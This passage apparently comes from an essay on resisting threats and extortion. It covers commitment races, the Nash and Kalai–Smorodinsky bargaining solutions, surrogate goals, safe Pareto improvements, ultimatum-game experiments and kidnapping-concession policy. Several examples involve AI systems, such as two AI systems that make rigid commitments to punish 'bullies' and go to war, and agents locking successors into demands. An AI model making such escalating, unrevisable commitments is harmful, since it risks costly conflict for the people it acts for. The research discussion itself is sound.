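One reader doubted that a rule should resist conditional threats at all. A burglar who could break into your house and take your gold has much less reason to try if you can defend it. Your defence harms him only if he tries to steal, so it is a conditional threat too, and a rule that ignored it would help burglars. A rule seems to need a baseline, or at least some idea of who owns what, if it is to resist the extortioner with the sluice but still take your defence into account.

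### More players, and bargains without money

Diffractor's first rule for more than two players divided them into two opposing teams in every possible way and averaged the results. It failed in an example where the players are the members of a shared house and a bomb that will explode unless somebody puts a dollar in it. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Whichever team it joined would have to provide the dollar, so the rule gave the bomb only slightly more than −1, although it could get 0 by exploding. The final version puts all the players in a random order instead of in teams, and guarantees each of them at least what they could secure alone.

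If the players can't pay each other, the calculation needs an exchange rate between their payoffs. More than one rate may be consistent with the result it produces, so a single bargain can have several ROSE solutions. All of them are at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but each player may favour a different one.

Diffractor would let the players bargain again over which solution to choose. Each round would guarantee both players a little more, until hardly anything was left to dispute. This is a conjecture, which Diffractor calls a "best bad idea". A reader objected that one obstinate player could still threaten to wreck everything to get the little that remained. Diffractor agreed that some opponents will be jerks, but thought it was at least possible to stop them from gaining by it. Nobody has proved, either, that a ROSE solution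 always exists when players can't pay each other.

In a later comment, Diffractor announced a rule that seemed to resist conditional threats as well, then found that it didn't. According to the same comment, a second replacement provably resists them, though a lot of work on it remained. Academic game theorists have mostly been extending the older solutions. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a simple formula for a value for games with any number of players, who can share information and threaten one another. For two players it equals the CoCo value, so the extortioner would still collect 7.5.

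## What happens when both sides commit?

A policy of refusing works if the extortioner stays at home once he learns that his neighbour never pays. But the extortioner can also adopt a policy of always signing his contract, under which he loses 6 if he backs down, without finding out what kind of neighbour he has. If everybody knows he does this, refusing can't deter him, so his neighbour is better off paying.

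| | Target would pay | Target never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner signs | (12, −12) | (−5, −20) |
| Extortioner doesn't sign | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The side that commits to a policy first, and makes sure the other side knows it, gets its way. If both sides commit without knowing what the other has decided, they can end up with payoffs of −5 and −20, and each then wishes it had given way.

### Racing to commit

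*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who care only about the consequences of their choices and not about how they came to face them. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control the other. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw his steering wheel out of the window wins, so each driver wants to do it as early as possible. If both do it at once, they crash.

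Who commits "first" here depends on what each agent knew about the other when he committed himself, not on clock time. If the extortioner signs a contract on Monday and his neighbour, who hasn't heard about it, swears on Tuesday never to pay, the neighbour hasn't moved second in this sense.

The race rewards people for committing before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution allows, and the other instead uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could hope for. When the two systems meet years later, they go to war.

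These standards can lead to very different divisions. Suppose Ann and Ben have $10 to divide, but Ben can't use more than $5. Nash's solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $6.67 and Ben $3.33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If Ann has committed to accepting no less than $6.67 and Ben no less than $5, they get nothing, even though each is only asking for what a reasonable standard of fairness would give them.

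Adding an escape clause, so that a commitment lapses if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one, may not help. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, explains why in its 2026 research agenda. In its example, two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something, and neither can check what the other has done until it is too late. Each could have included an escape clause, but an opponent who knew about the clause would demand more.

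*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that it was enough to avoid predicting the other side until you had committed yourself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The paper now claims only that its proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

### Why should the other side respond to you?

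In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) objects to the usual advice to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. The advice works if the other side chooses its policy as the best response to yours. But you don't choose your policy as the best response to theirs, because you don't want them to exploit you. They may reason the same way and make an unconditional demand, expecting many people to yield.

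The advice would also work if nearly everyone followed it, but DiGiovanni doubts that even very capable agents would all do so. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still disagree about what game they are playing or what others are likely to do. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since fewer people accept them than accept fair ones, but he thinks some agents may find them worth the risk.

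Updateless decision theory helps an agent avoid careless commitments, because the agent can always do what a wiser version of itself would have committed to. But it doesn't remove the difficulty. If two updateless agents both ignore what they learn about each other's demands, so as not to lose bargaining power, they are back in a game of chicken. Each does what looked best according to its own initial beliefs, and those beliefs may not match.

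At the stream, a target does better to refuse than to pay if fewer than 60% of demanders would go ahead regardless. The symmetry objection is that extortioners can raise this share by committing to go ahead regardless themselves. If enough of them did so to push it above 60%, targets would do better to pay, and every extortioner would profit. Until then, each extortioner who commits loses 5 whenever he meets a refuser, so he would rather let others commit. Targets have a similar problem, since a lone refuser loses his water without changing what extortioners expect.

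The stream can run dry even when both men act sensibly on their beliefs. Signing is worthwhile for the extortioner if he thinks the chance of payment is above 29%, so he signs if he thinks half of all targets pay. His neighbour refuses to pay if he thinks only a third of demanders would go ahead regardless.

Factors not included in the table may favour one side. For example, targets can band together or pass a law against paying. But an extortioner who loses only 5 in a stand-off can withstand more stand-offs than a neighbour who loses 20.

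### The rock with $9 written on it

The extreme case of an opponent who ignores your policy is a rock with "$9" written on it. In the ultimatum game, the rock counts as rejecting any offer below $9, like Yudkowsky's robot. Your best response is to give it $9. The rock seems to do better than you because it can't think, so a clever player apparently has a reason to become more like a rock.

It would be absurd never to yield to something that can't change course. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you swerve, and nobody would call that giving in to blackmail. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* makes the same point about a "5%-Bot", a proposer that always offers 5% of the money without thinking. If nothing else controls the bot, the responder should take the 5%, even if she is updateless.

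One reply is that the real player is whoever put the rock there. A man who leaves a rock in his place and comes back later for the $9 is still bargaining, and so is a company that makes its customer service staff turn down complaints and gives them no power to negotiate. The origin test applies here too, so you yield to a rock that was there anyway but refuse one that somebody put there because he expected people to yield.

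This assumes that you can tell the two kinds of rock apart, and that the builder considered how people like you would respond. He may have acted before he met you, but he needs to have predicted your policy, or at least learned what people generally do. If he puts out rocks without considering how people will respond, refusing them doesn't reduce their number. DiGiovanni's objection is that he may have decided not to consider it.

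Another reply is probabilistic refusal, which means refusing the rock's offer at random, just often enough that the rock averages slightly less than the $5 its builder could have got by playing fairly himself. You don't need to know who built the rock to do this, but you average only about 55 cents. If the rock was there by accident, you have given up an average of about 45 cents for nothing.

This reply also assumes that the builder knows your policy before deciding whether to build, and that he can't find easier opponents. If everyone he meets uses Yudkowsky's formula, the rock earns him about $4.97 on average. But if one person in a hundred hands over the $9, the average rises to $5.01 and the rock is worth building. If the other 99 flatly refused, the average would be only 9 cents. Accepting some of the time therefore deters him only if almost nobody always gives in, while flat refusal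 can deter him even if more people do.

### Models of costly stand-offs

In the economist Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), two bargainers decide at the same time whether to try to commit themselves to a demand. Neither knows yet how much he would lose by backing down. Crawford showed that two rational bargainers may both try to commit to incompatible demands. If each then finds he would lose too much by backing down, they miss a deal that would have benefited them both.

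Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), showed that the problem can be worse than this. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and would split it evenly if neither were committed. Each can try to commit to a demand, with an 80% chance of success. If you expect the other person to try for all $10, you should do the same. If his attempt works, you get nothing whatever you do. If it fails, you get $10 if your own attempt works and $5 otherwise. But when both try for everything, there is a 64% chance that both succeed and the money is lost, so each averages only $1.80.

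If attempts to commit are free, there is also a peaceful equilibrium in which each person commits to demanding $5. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that even a tiny cost eliminates this equilibrium. Suppose an attempt costs one cent. If you expect the other person to demand $5, you can save your cent by doing nothing and still get $5. But if he expects you to do nothing, he can demand all $10. As long as attempts sometimes fail and cost little, the only equilibrium is the one in which both try to commit to demanding all $10.

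In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul model bargaining in which a few people are completely inflexible and always insist on the same share. The rest are flexible but can pretend not to be. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in, even though delay leaves both worse off.

Suppose each of two people has a one in ten chance of being inflexible and demanding $6 of the $10, and that each month's delay reduces the value of the money by 1%. A flexible person has to be indifferent between taking $4 now and waiting for $6, which happens if the other side gives in at a rate of about 2% a month. The stand-off can therefore last nine and a half years, after which anyone still holding out is inflexible. Flexible people average only $4 each, the same as if they had given in at once, so the delay costs two of them a fifth of the money.

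Abreu and Gul's main results are more encouraging. If both sides can make offers frequently, the outcome hardly depends on the rules for who makes an offer when. If inflexible people come in enough varieties, then as they become very rare, the delay disappears and the more patient side gets the larger share, or the two sides split the money evenly if they are equally patient. Still, even a few inflexible people give everyone else a reason to imitate them.

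### Giving the threat a harmless target

If some stand-offs are unavoidable, it makes sense to limit the damage. Two proposals for doing this were written with software agents in mind. Such agents may be able to change their goals, or show them to others, more easily than people can.

A surrogate goal is something harmless that a target arranges to care about, so that people threaten it instead of what he valued before. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, a woman who fears death threats makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. An extortioner should then threaten to make the sphere, and if the bargaining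 fails, he makes a useless sphere instead of killing her.

Suppose the neighbour in the stream example pays 70% of the time when somebody threatens his water. Once the extortioner has signed, he gains 6.9 on average and the neighbour loses 14.4, of which 6 comes from the diversions. Now suppose the neighbour makes himself hate the idea of a blue tower on the extortioner's land as much as he hates losing his water. Building one would cost the extortioner 5, the same as diverting the stream. If the extortioner threatens to build it instead and the neighbour responds as before, the extortioner still averages 6.9. By his original preferences, the neighbour now loses only the 8.4 he pays on average, because a blue tower does him no harm.

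This works only if the extortioner finds the new threat just as effective as the old one.

| Threat | Cost of carrying it out | Chance that target pays | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the stream | 5 | 70% | 6.90 |
| Build the tower | 5 | 70% | 6.90 |
| Build the tower, if it costs more | 8 | 70% | 6.00 |
| Build the tower, if the target minds it less | 5 | 50% | 3.50 |
| Build the tower, if it is cheap | 0.5 | 70% | 8.25 |

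If the tower costs too much, or the neighbour gives in less often, the extortioner goes back to threatening to divert the stream. If the tower is cheap, he gladly switches to it, but it also attracts extortioners who wouldn't have bothered to threaten the stream. The best tower costs very slightly less than diversion, which gives the extortioner a reason to switch without attracting many others.

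Baumann calls a surrogate goal "threatener-neutral" if it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. He wants this partly because, if a surrogate goal made extortioners worse off, they would have a reason to punish people for adopting it, and they would target what those people originally cared about.

In practice, the neighbour may not know what each threat would cost the man upstream. Baumann (2019) models this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information* and finds it hard to keep a surrogate goal neutral while ensuring that threats target it. For example, if a tower would cost some extortioners 3 and others 7, the second group will keep threatening the stream. Lowering the cost enough to tempt them would make threats more attractive to the first group, so the surrogate would not be neutral.

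The extortioner also has to believe that the neighbour really hates blue towers. If he doesn't, he threatens the water as before, which leaves the neighbour no worse off than if the neighbour had never tried. The extortioner might also threaten both the water and the tower to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate that can grow, so that an extortioner who wants more pressure can threaten a taller tower.

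Yudkowsky objected that a person who has come to hate the tower has a reason to repeat the trick and acquire a third aversion to protect himself from towers. The person would also want to lose his hatred, since it attracts threats. Baumann answered that the person must either commit to keeping his new goals or be updateless, in which case he can respond to the threats as if he hated towers without changing what he wants.

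A surrogate goal doesn't stop the farmer from diverting the stream if his neighbour won't pay, because he wants the water for his crops and has no use for a tower.

### Improvements that are safe for everyone

A safe Pareto improvement changes how people play a game so that none of them ends up worse off, however they would have played the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, where people send representatives to play for them. By default, each person tells their representative to play as well as it can. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the people can agree on other instructions that are sure to leave everyone at least as well off, without predicting what the representatives would have done by default.

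The word "safe" matters because people often disagree about what would happen without an agreement. Two drivers about to play chicken could agree to toss a coin instead, but a driver who is sure the other will swerve would expect to lose by agreeing.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example that gets round this. If both drivers drive on, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. One driver also has an option he would never use, which gives him 0 and the other driver 8. The drivers first agree what each pair of written moves will make them do, then write their moves on slips of paper instead of acting on them directly. With the right agreement, including some payments between them, every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3 and 3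 becomes 4. For example, if both write "drive on", they crash only 5 times in 12 and otherwise both swerve.

The game on paper has the same structure as the original, so the drivers have no reason to play it differently. A driver who expected to win still gets his 5, and in every other case he does better than before. The argument assumes that nobody uses an option that is worse for him whatever the other player does, and that people play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and in the scale of the payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally.

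The stream game has no improvement of this kind, even with payments. Its total payoff is already as high as possible both when the target pays and when the extortioner stays at home, so changing either outcome would make someone worse off. Any rescaling that keeps both outcomes fixed also leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's methods, which does work here, the two men sell an outsider a ticket that pays 25 if their slips would have led to diversion. In that case they leave the stream alone, and the extortioner pays the ticket holder 5 and his neighbour pays 20. Each man loses as much as he would have lost from diversion, so neither has a reason to play differently. An outsider who thinks the chance of diversion is 10% would pay up to 2.5 for the ticket, and the two men can share the money. To keep the sale from affecting their choices, the men must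 make no other commitments before it, the buyer must have no way to influence them, and they mustn't learn the price until they have chosen, since it would show what the buyer expects them to do.

The same paper measures how often various improvements exist, using 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Letting the players pay each other, or destroy some of their own payoffs, produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did. But players often have more than one improvement to choose from, and payments tended to make the choice more contentious because players can haggle over who gets the gain.

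*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this problem for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Here, a safe Pareto improvement is a change to the programs that never leaves either player worse off, whatever programs they started with, and sometimes leaves at least one better off. The programs achieve this by renegotiating. Each makes its usual demand, but if the demands clash, it looks for an outcome that is better for both players and that the other program also accepts.

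In one example, two assistants are arranging a meeting between their users. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, nobody meets and both users get 0. With renegotiation, each assistant can still insist on the slot its user prefers, and they can fall back on the third if they clash.

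The main theorem guarantees each player a floor, the lowest payoff he gets in any efficient outcome (one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other). In the meeting example the floor is 1 for each. According to the theorem, if a program might leave its player below his floor, he likes a version that also accepts suitable fallback outcomes at least as much. If both players use such versions, both get at least their floors, so neither does worse than if he had given in completely. The fallback doesn't weaken a player's bargaining position because it never gives his opponent more than the opponent would have got from the clash or from giving in, whichever is better.

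The theorem assumes that each player is certain the other won't punish him for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding these fallbacks. Players who are indifferent between two programs must also choose the one that accepts more outcomes. The rule for choosing among acceptable outcomes must never leave anyone worse off when it gains options that everybody likes at least as well. The programs must also be readable, but *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency can make aggressive commitments more believable. Even if all these conditions hold, players may do no better than the floor.

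If the only question at the stream is whether the neighbour pays the 12, the floor is 0 for the extortioner and −12 for his neighbour. They could reach it by agreeing that, if the extortioner signs and the neighbour refuses, the neighbour will give 12 to the village church and the water will keep flowing. Both would do better than without the agreement, when the extortioner gets −5 and the neighbour −20.

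This arrangement would also benefit extortioners. The man upstream used to lose 5 when the neighbour refused, and now he loses nothing, so he might as well threaten everybody. The neighbour's policy of refusing would have deterred some extortioners, but now he loses 12 every time he refuses. The fallback is safe if the threat would have been made anyway, but it can also prompt threats that otherwise wouldn't have been made.

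The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem. It expects people to accept such an arrangement only if the arrangement doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and it distinguishes two versions of this condition. The first requires a player to make the same demands whether or not his opponent takes part, and the second requires him to make the same demands whether or not he expects his opponent to take part. An extortioner who would have stayed at home if there were no church fund would then have to stay at home when there is one, and his neighbour would need some way to check that he was doing so.

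## Does refusal deter threats in practice?

Threats prevented by a policy of refusing leave no record, so nobody can count them directly. Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem because the experimenters set the payoffs and see every choice. They also show whether people care how a bad offer came about, which people must do to refuse extortioners and still trade with farmers.

### The same offer with different alternatives

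In a mini ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between two divisions of $10. One always gives the proposer $8 and the responder $2, while the experimenters vary the other. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders reject the $8/$2 offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. A responder who cared only about the final payoffs would treat that offer the same way every time.

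In *Fairness overrides reputation*, Güney and Newell (2013) repeated the experiment with 50 psychology students in Sydney, who believed other students were making the offers, although a computer made them. *There's Something about a Fair Split* describes a similar test with 50 people. In the largest of these studies, *Reciprocity models revisited*, Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer (2024) had 427 students in Hamburg respond to offers online. The table shows how many people rejected the $2.

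| What the proposer could have offered instead | Güney and Newell | *There's Something about a Fair Split* | Hinz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even split | 60% | 47% | 57% |
| Most of the money | 42% | 39% | 48% |
| Even less than $2 | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| Nothing else | 14% | 22% | 36% |

A proposer who passes over an even split is somewhat like the extortioner, who could have left the stream alone without losing anything. In all three studies, responders rejected such a proposer more often than one who had no alternative, by between 22 and 46 percentage points.

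Some people apparently resent missing a better offer even when nobody decided to withhold it. Güney and Newell ran another version with 45 people in which the proposer no longer controlled which offer he made. In that version, 37% still rejected a $2 offer if an even split had been possible, compared with 22% if $2 was the only possible offer.

Adding worse options can also make a greedy offer look better. 245 of the Hamburg students rejected the $2 when the proposer's only alternative was an even split, but only 214 did when he could also have offered $1 or nothing. Negotiators who present an invasion as the default seem to exploit the same habit of judging an offer against worse alternatives.

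None of these proposers threatened anyone, so the experiments can't show whether the same people would refuse an extortioner and pay a farmer. The stakes were also tiny. The rejected offer was worth one Australian dollar in Sydney, and the Hamburg responders could expect to earn less than a euro each for about twenty minutes' work.

### What the rejecters want

Between 14% and 36% of responders rejected the $2 even when the proposer had no alternative. They couldn't have hoped to make him more generous, so most of them presumably had a sincere preference for getting nothing over being so far behind.

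One theory is that people give up money by rejecting unfair offers in order to uphold a norm that benefits everybody. If so, the same people should also be unusually cooperative in other games. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) tested this with three games in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give the other. In the trust game, one player hands over money, which grows, and the other decides how much to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. People who rejected unfair offers were no more generous or cooperative than other people in any of these games. Their answers to questions afterwards suggested that they were refusing to accept an inferior status, much like the plumber who turned down $6 an hour.

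In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) recruited extraordinarily altruistic adults and found that they rejected unfair offers no more often than a comparison group did.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, trace rejection to spite, by which they mean a dislike of having less than the other player. Suppose that every dollar by which the proposer is ahead bothers a responder as much as losing *α* dollars. If she accepts *x* dollars out of 10, the result is worth

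*x* − *α*(10 − 2*x*)

to her, and rejecting is worth 0. She therefore rejects any offer below 10*α*/(1 + 2*α*). If *α* is 0, she accepts everything, and if it is above 1/3, she rejects $2. However large *α* is, she never rejects an even split.

Their full model adds a moral concern, the weight a person gives to what would happen if everybody acted as she does. This can raise the lowest offer she accepts, but without some spite she would accept any offer. They then used data from an earlier experiment to sort people into three types. Two of the types reject low offers, but in the dictator game one of these gives nothing and the other gives a substantial share. People who are "spiteful" in this sense therefore include generous people who hate being treated as inferiors, as well as people like the quarrelsome landowner.

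The estimates depend on the model's formula, and they imply fewer rejections than other experiments have found. Spite alone also can't explain the results of the mini ultimatum games, because the same *α* predicts the same response to an offer whatever else the proposer could have offered.

Some responders probably reject low offers to teach proposers to offer more. In another of Güney and Newell's experiments, 96 people played repeatedly and could build reputations. On average, 49% of responders rejected the $2 when the proposer had no alternative, compared with 14% in the one-off game. The rate ranged from 17% to 74% across rounds, though, so the average is not very reliable.

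### Do people who refuse get better offers?

Communities that reject low offers seem to receive higher ones. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, compares farmers in Kenya with students in the United States. When offered 30% of the money, 52% of the farmers accepted, compared with 85% of the students. A farmer who offered 30% would therefore keep 36% of the money on average, while one who offered 40% would keep 58%, because nearly every farmer accepted 40%. Among the students, offering 30% earned the proposer the most. In each group, the most profitable offer was also the most common.

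We would expect this if refusal worked, but the proposers came from the same communities as the responders, so the farmers may have offered 40% because they thought it was fair. The proposers also didn't know which responder they were facing, so a farmer who would have accepted any offer benefited from his neighbours' reputation as much as one who would have refused a low offer.

Competition between responders weakens the effect. In another experiment that CORE Econ describes, a proposer made the same offer to two responders and needed only one of them to accept. The average accepted offer fell from 43% of the money to 26%. A responder who refuses may get nothing while the proposer makes a deal with the other.

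### Extortion in the laboratory

William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player can extort the other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The extortioner cooperates often enough that his partner would earn most by always cooperating, but defects often enough to take the larger share of the gains. He implicitly threatens to defect more if his partner does.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a later analysis of the same data, lists the payoffs. Each player got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the other player got nothing.

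The harshest program never cooperated after the student had defected. After the student had cooperated, it cooperated 69% of the time if it had also cooperated in that round, and 54% of the time if it hadn't. A student who always cooperated would have averaged about 19 cents a round and earned the program about 37, while one who always defected would have held them both to 10.

Most students didn't give in to extortion. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against two extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against two generous programs that let their partners come out ahead. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated. The extortionate programs still earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The harshest program averaged only 19.2 cents. For every 10% less that a student cooperated,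 that program lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1 cents.

Refusal therefore made extortion a poor strategy, but it couldn't deter these extortioners, because the programs, like the rock with "$9" written on it, couldn't change course. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about which strategy earns more.

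Human extortioners can change their strategy, and whether they do seems to depend on what else they could gain. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, because the victim then does best by giving in. In other games, their attempts make cooperation break down.

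*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which players could earn a €10 bonus for outdoing their partners. The partners of extortionate players often defected in response, even though this cost them money. The extortionate players were still no more willing to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. Excluding the bonus, they earned less than the generous players in groups where no bonus was offered, but the bonus put them ahead. Rather like the extortioner's contract, the bonus gave extortionate players a reason to continue that their partners' refusals couldn't remove.

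Power has a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 29 players could have a partner replaced, and 13 of them behaved as extortioners. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the other 16 powerful players and their partners both averaged 22.1. The extortioners' partners cooperated in 59.2% of rounds, even though the extortioners cooperated in only 37.1%. It is hard to maintain a policy of refusing if the other side can replace you with someone more obliging.

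### Kidnappers and governments

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from terrorist kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups according to how often they made concessions. They used a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnappings to change abruptly and estimates the dates of those changes. They found that, depending on the group of countries, terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013.

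If these estimates are right, successes in the later period increased kidnappings by about 60 to 90 percent. But governments didn't pay or refuse at random. A terrorist group that is growing stronger might both win more concessions and take more hostages, even if the concessions didn't encourage kidnapping.

The United States says it makes no concessions, yet 84 of its citizens became victims between 2001 and the study's publication, more than from any other country. Sandler thinks the number would have been much higher if the United States had paid. That may well be true, but the total also depends on how many Americans work in dangerous places and how much publicity a group gets from capturing one. We can't observe the same country over the same years with the opposite policy.

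In 2014, Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the research institute RAND, called the evidence that refusing concessions deters kidnappers "meager and unconvincing", according to The Times of Israel. He still thought governments had other good reasons to refuse, such as that ransoms can pay for further attacks and that releasing prisoners undermines the courts. He thought the most effective way to reduce kidnappings was to destroy the groups responsible.

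Other critics doubt that the kidnappers are mainly after money. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an article in favour of paying, points out that terrorists usually begin with political demands and ask for a ransom later. The Islamic State held 17 hostages in Syria for many months before it demanded any ransom. It reportedly asked for 100 million euros for the American journalist James Foley, which the article takes as a sign that the group wasn't very interested in being paid. A group that values a filmed killing as propaganda is more like the farmer than the extortioner, because it gains something from a refusal even though it may be willing to sell its hostage.

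### Policies that governments announce and policies they keep

A study of refusal has to establish which governments really refuse, and their public statements are unreliable evidence of this. Boston University's *POV*, an opinion article from the time of the Islamic State killings, contrasts the American and British position with that of France and Spain, which had implicitly acknowledged helping to arrange payments. Beginning in 2014, United Nations Security Council resolutions called on states to stop terrorists from benefiting from ransoms, but they didn't expressly forbid payment, and some states continued to pay.

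The United States hasn't always refused either. According to a student review at the Harvard Kennedy School, George Washington, John Adams and Thomas Jefferson authorized payments to the Barbary pirates of North Africa. The Johnson, Nixon and Carter administrations also negotiated with terrorist groups.

A refusal policy with exceptions may deter nobody. The extortioner at the stream profits if more than about 29% of his threats succeed, so he would keep threatening an owner who announces that he never pays but secretly pays one time in three. A researcher who classed this owner as a refuser would mistakenly conclude that refusal doesn't work. A researcher could also mistakenly conclude that refusal works, because a government that has never paid may simply have faced few kidnappers.

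Refusal also deters kidnappers only if they know the policy before they act. A gang that seizes a busload of foreigners may not learn their nationalities until later. By then it has taken most of the risk, so it has less to lose by trying for a ransom.

### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. These criminals mostly want to be paid, so refusal should affect them more than it affects a group seeking publicity. But withholding a key costs them almost nothing, so their main expense is the attack. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 and the ransom is $100,000. Attacking is profitable as long as more than one victim in a hundred pays. If the share of victims who pay fell from 60% to 30%, the criminals would lose half their income, but attacking would still be profitable.

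A fall in total payments is therefore weak evidence of deterrence. Payments could fall because victims have better backups or attackers demand less, even if there are as many attacks as before. A legal ban on paying makes the figures harder to interpret, because victims who pay illegally will try to hide it and may be counted as having refused.

Counting attacks on organizations that a ban does and doesn't cover would be a better test, but could still mislead. Suppose public bodies and private firms each suffer 100 attacks a year, and then a ban is introduced that covers only public bodies. If criminals move 20 attacks from public bodies to firms, the counts become 80 and 120. Public bodies now seem much safer than firms, although the total hasn't changed.
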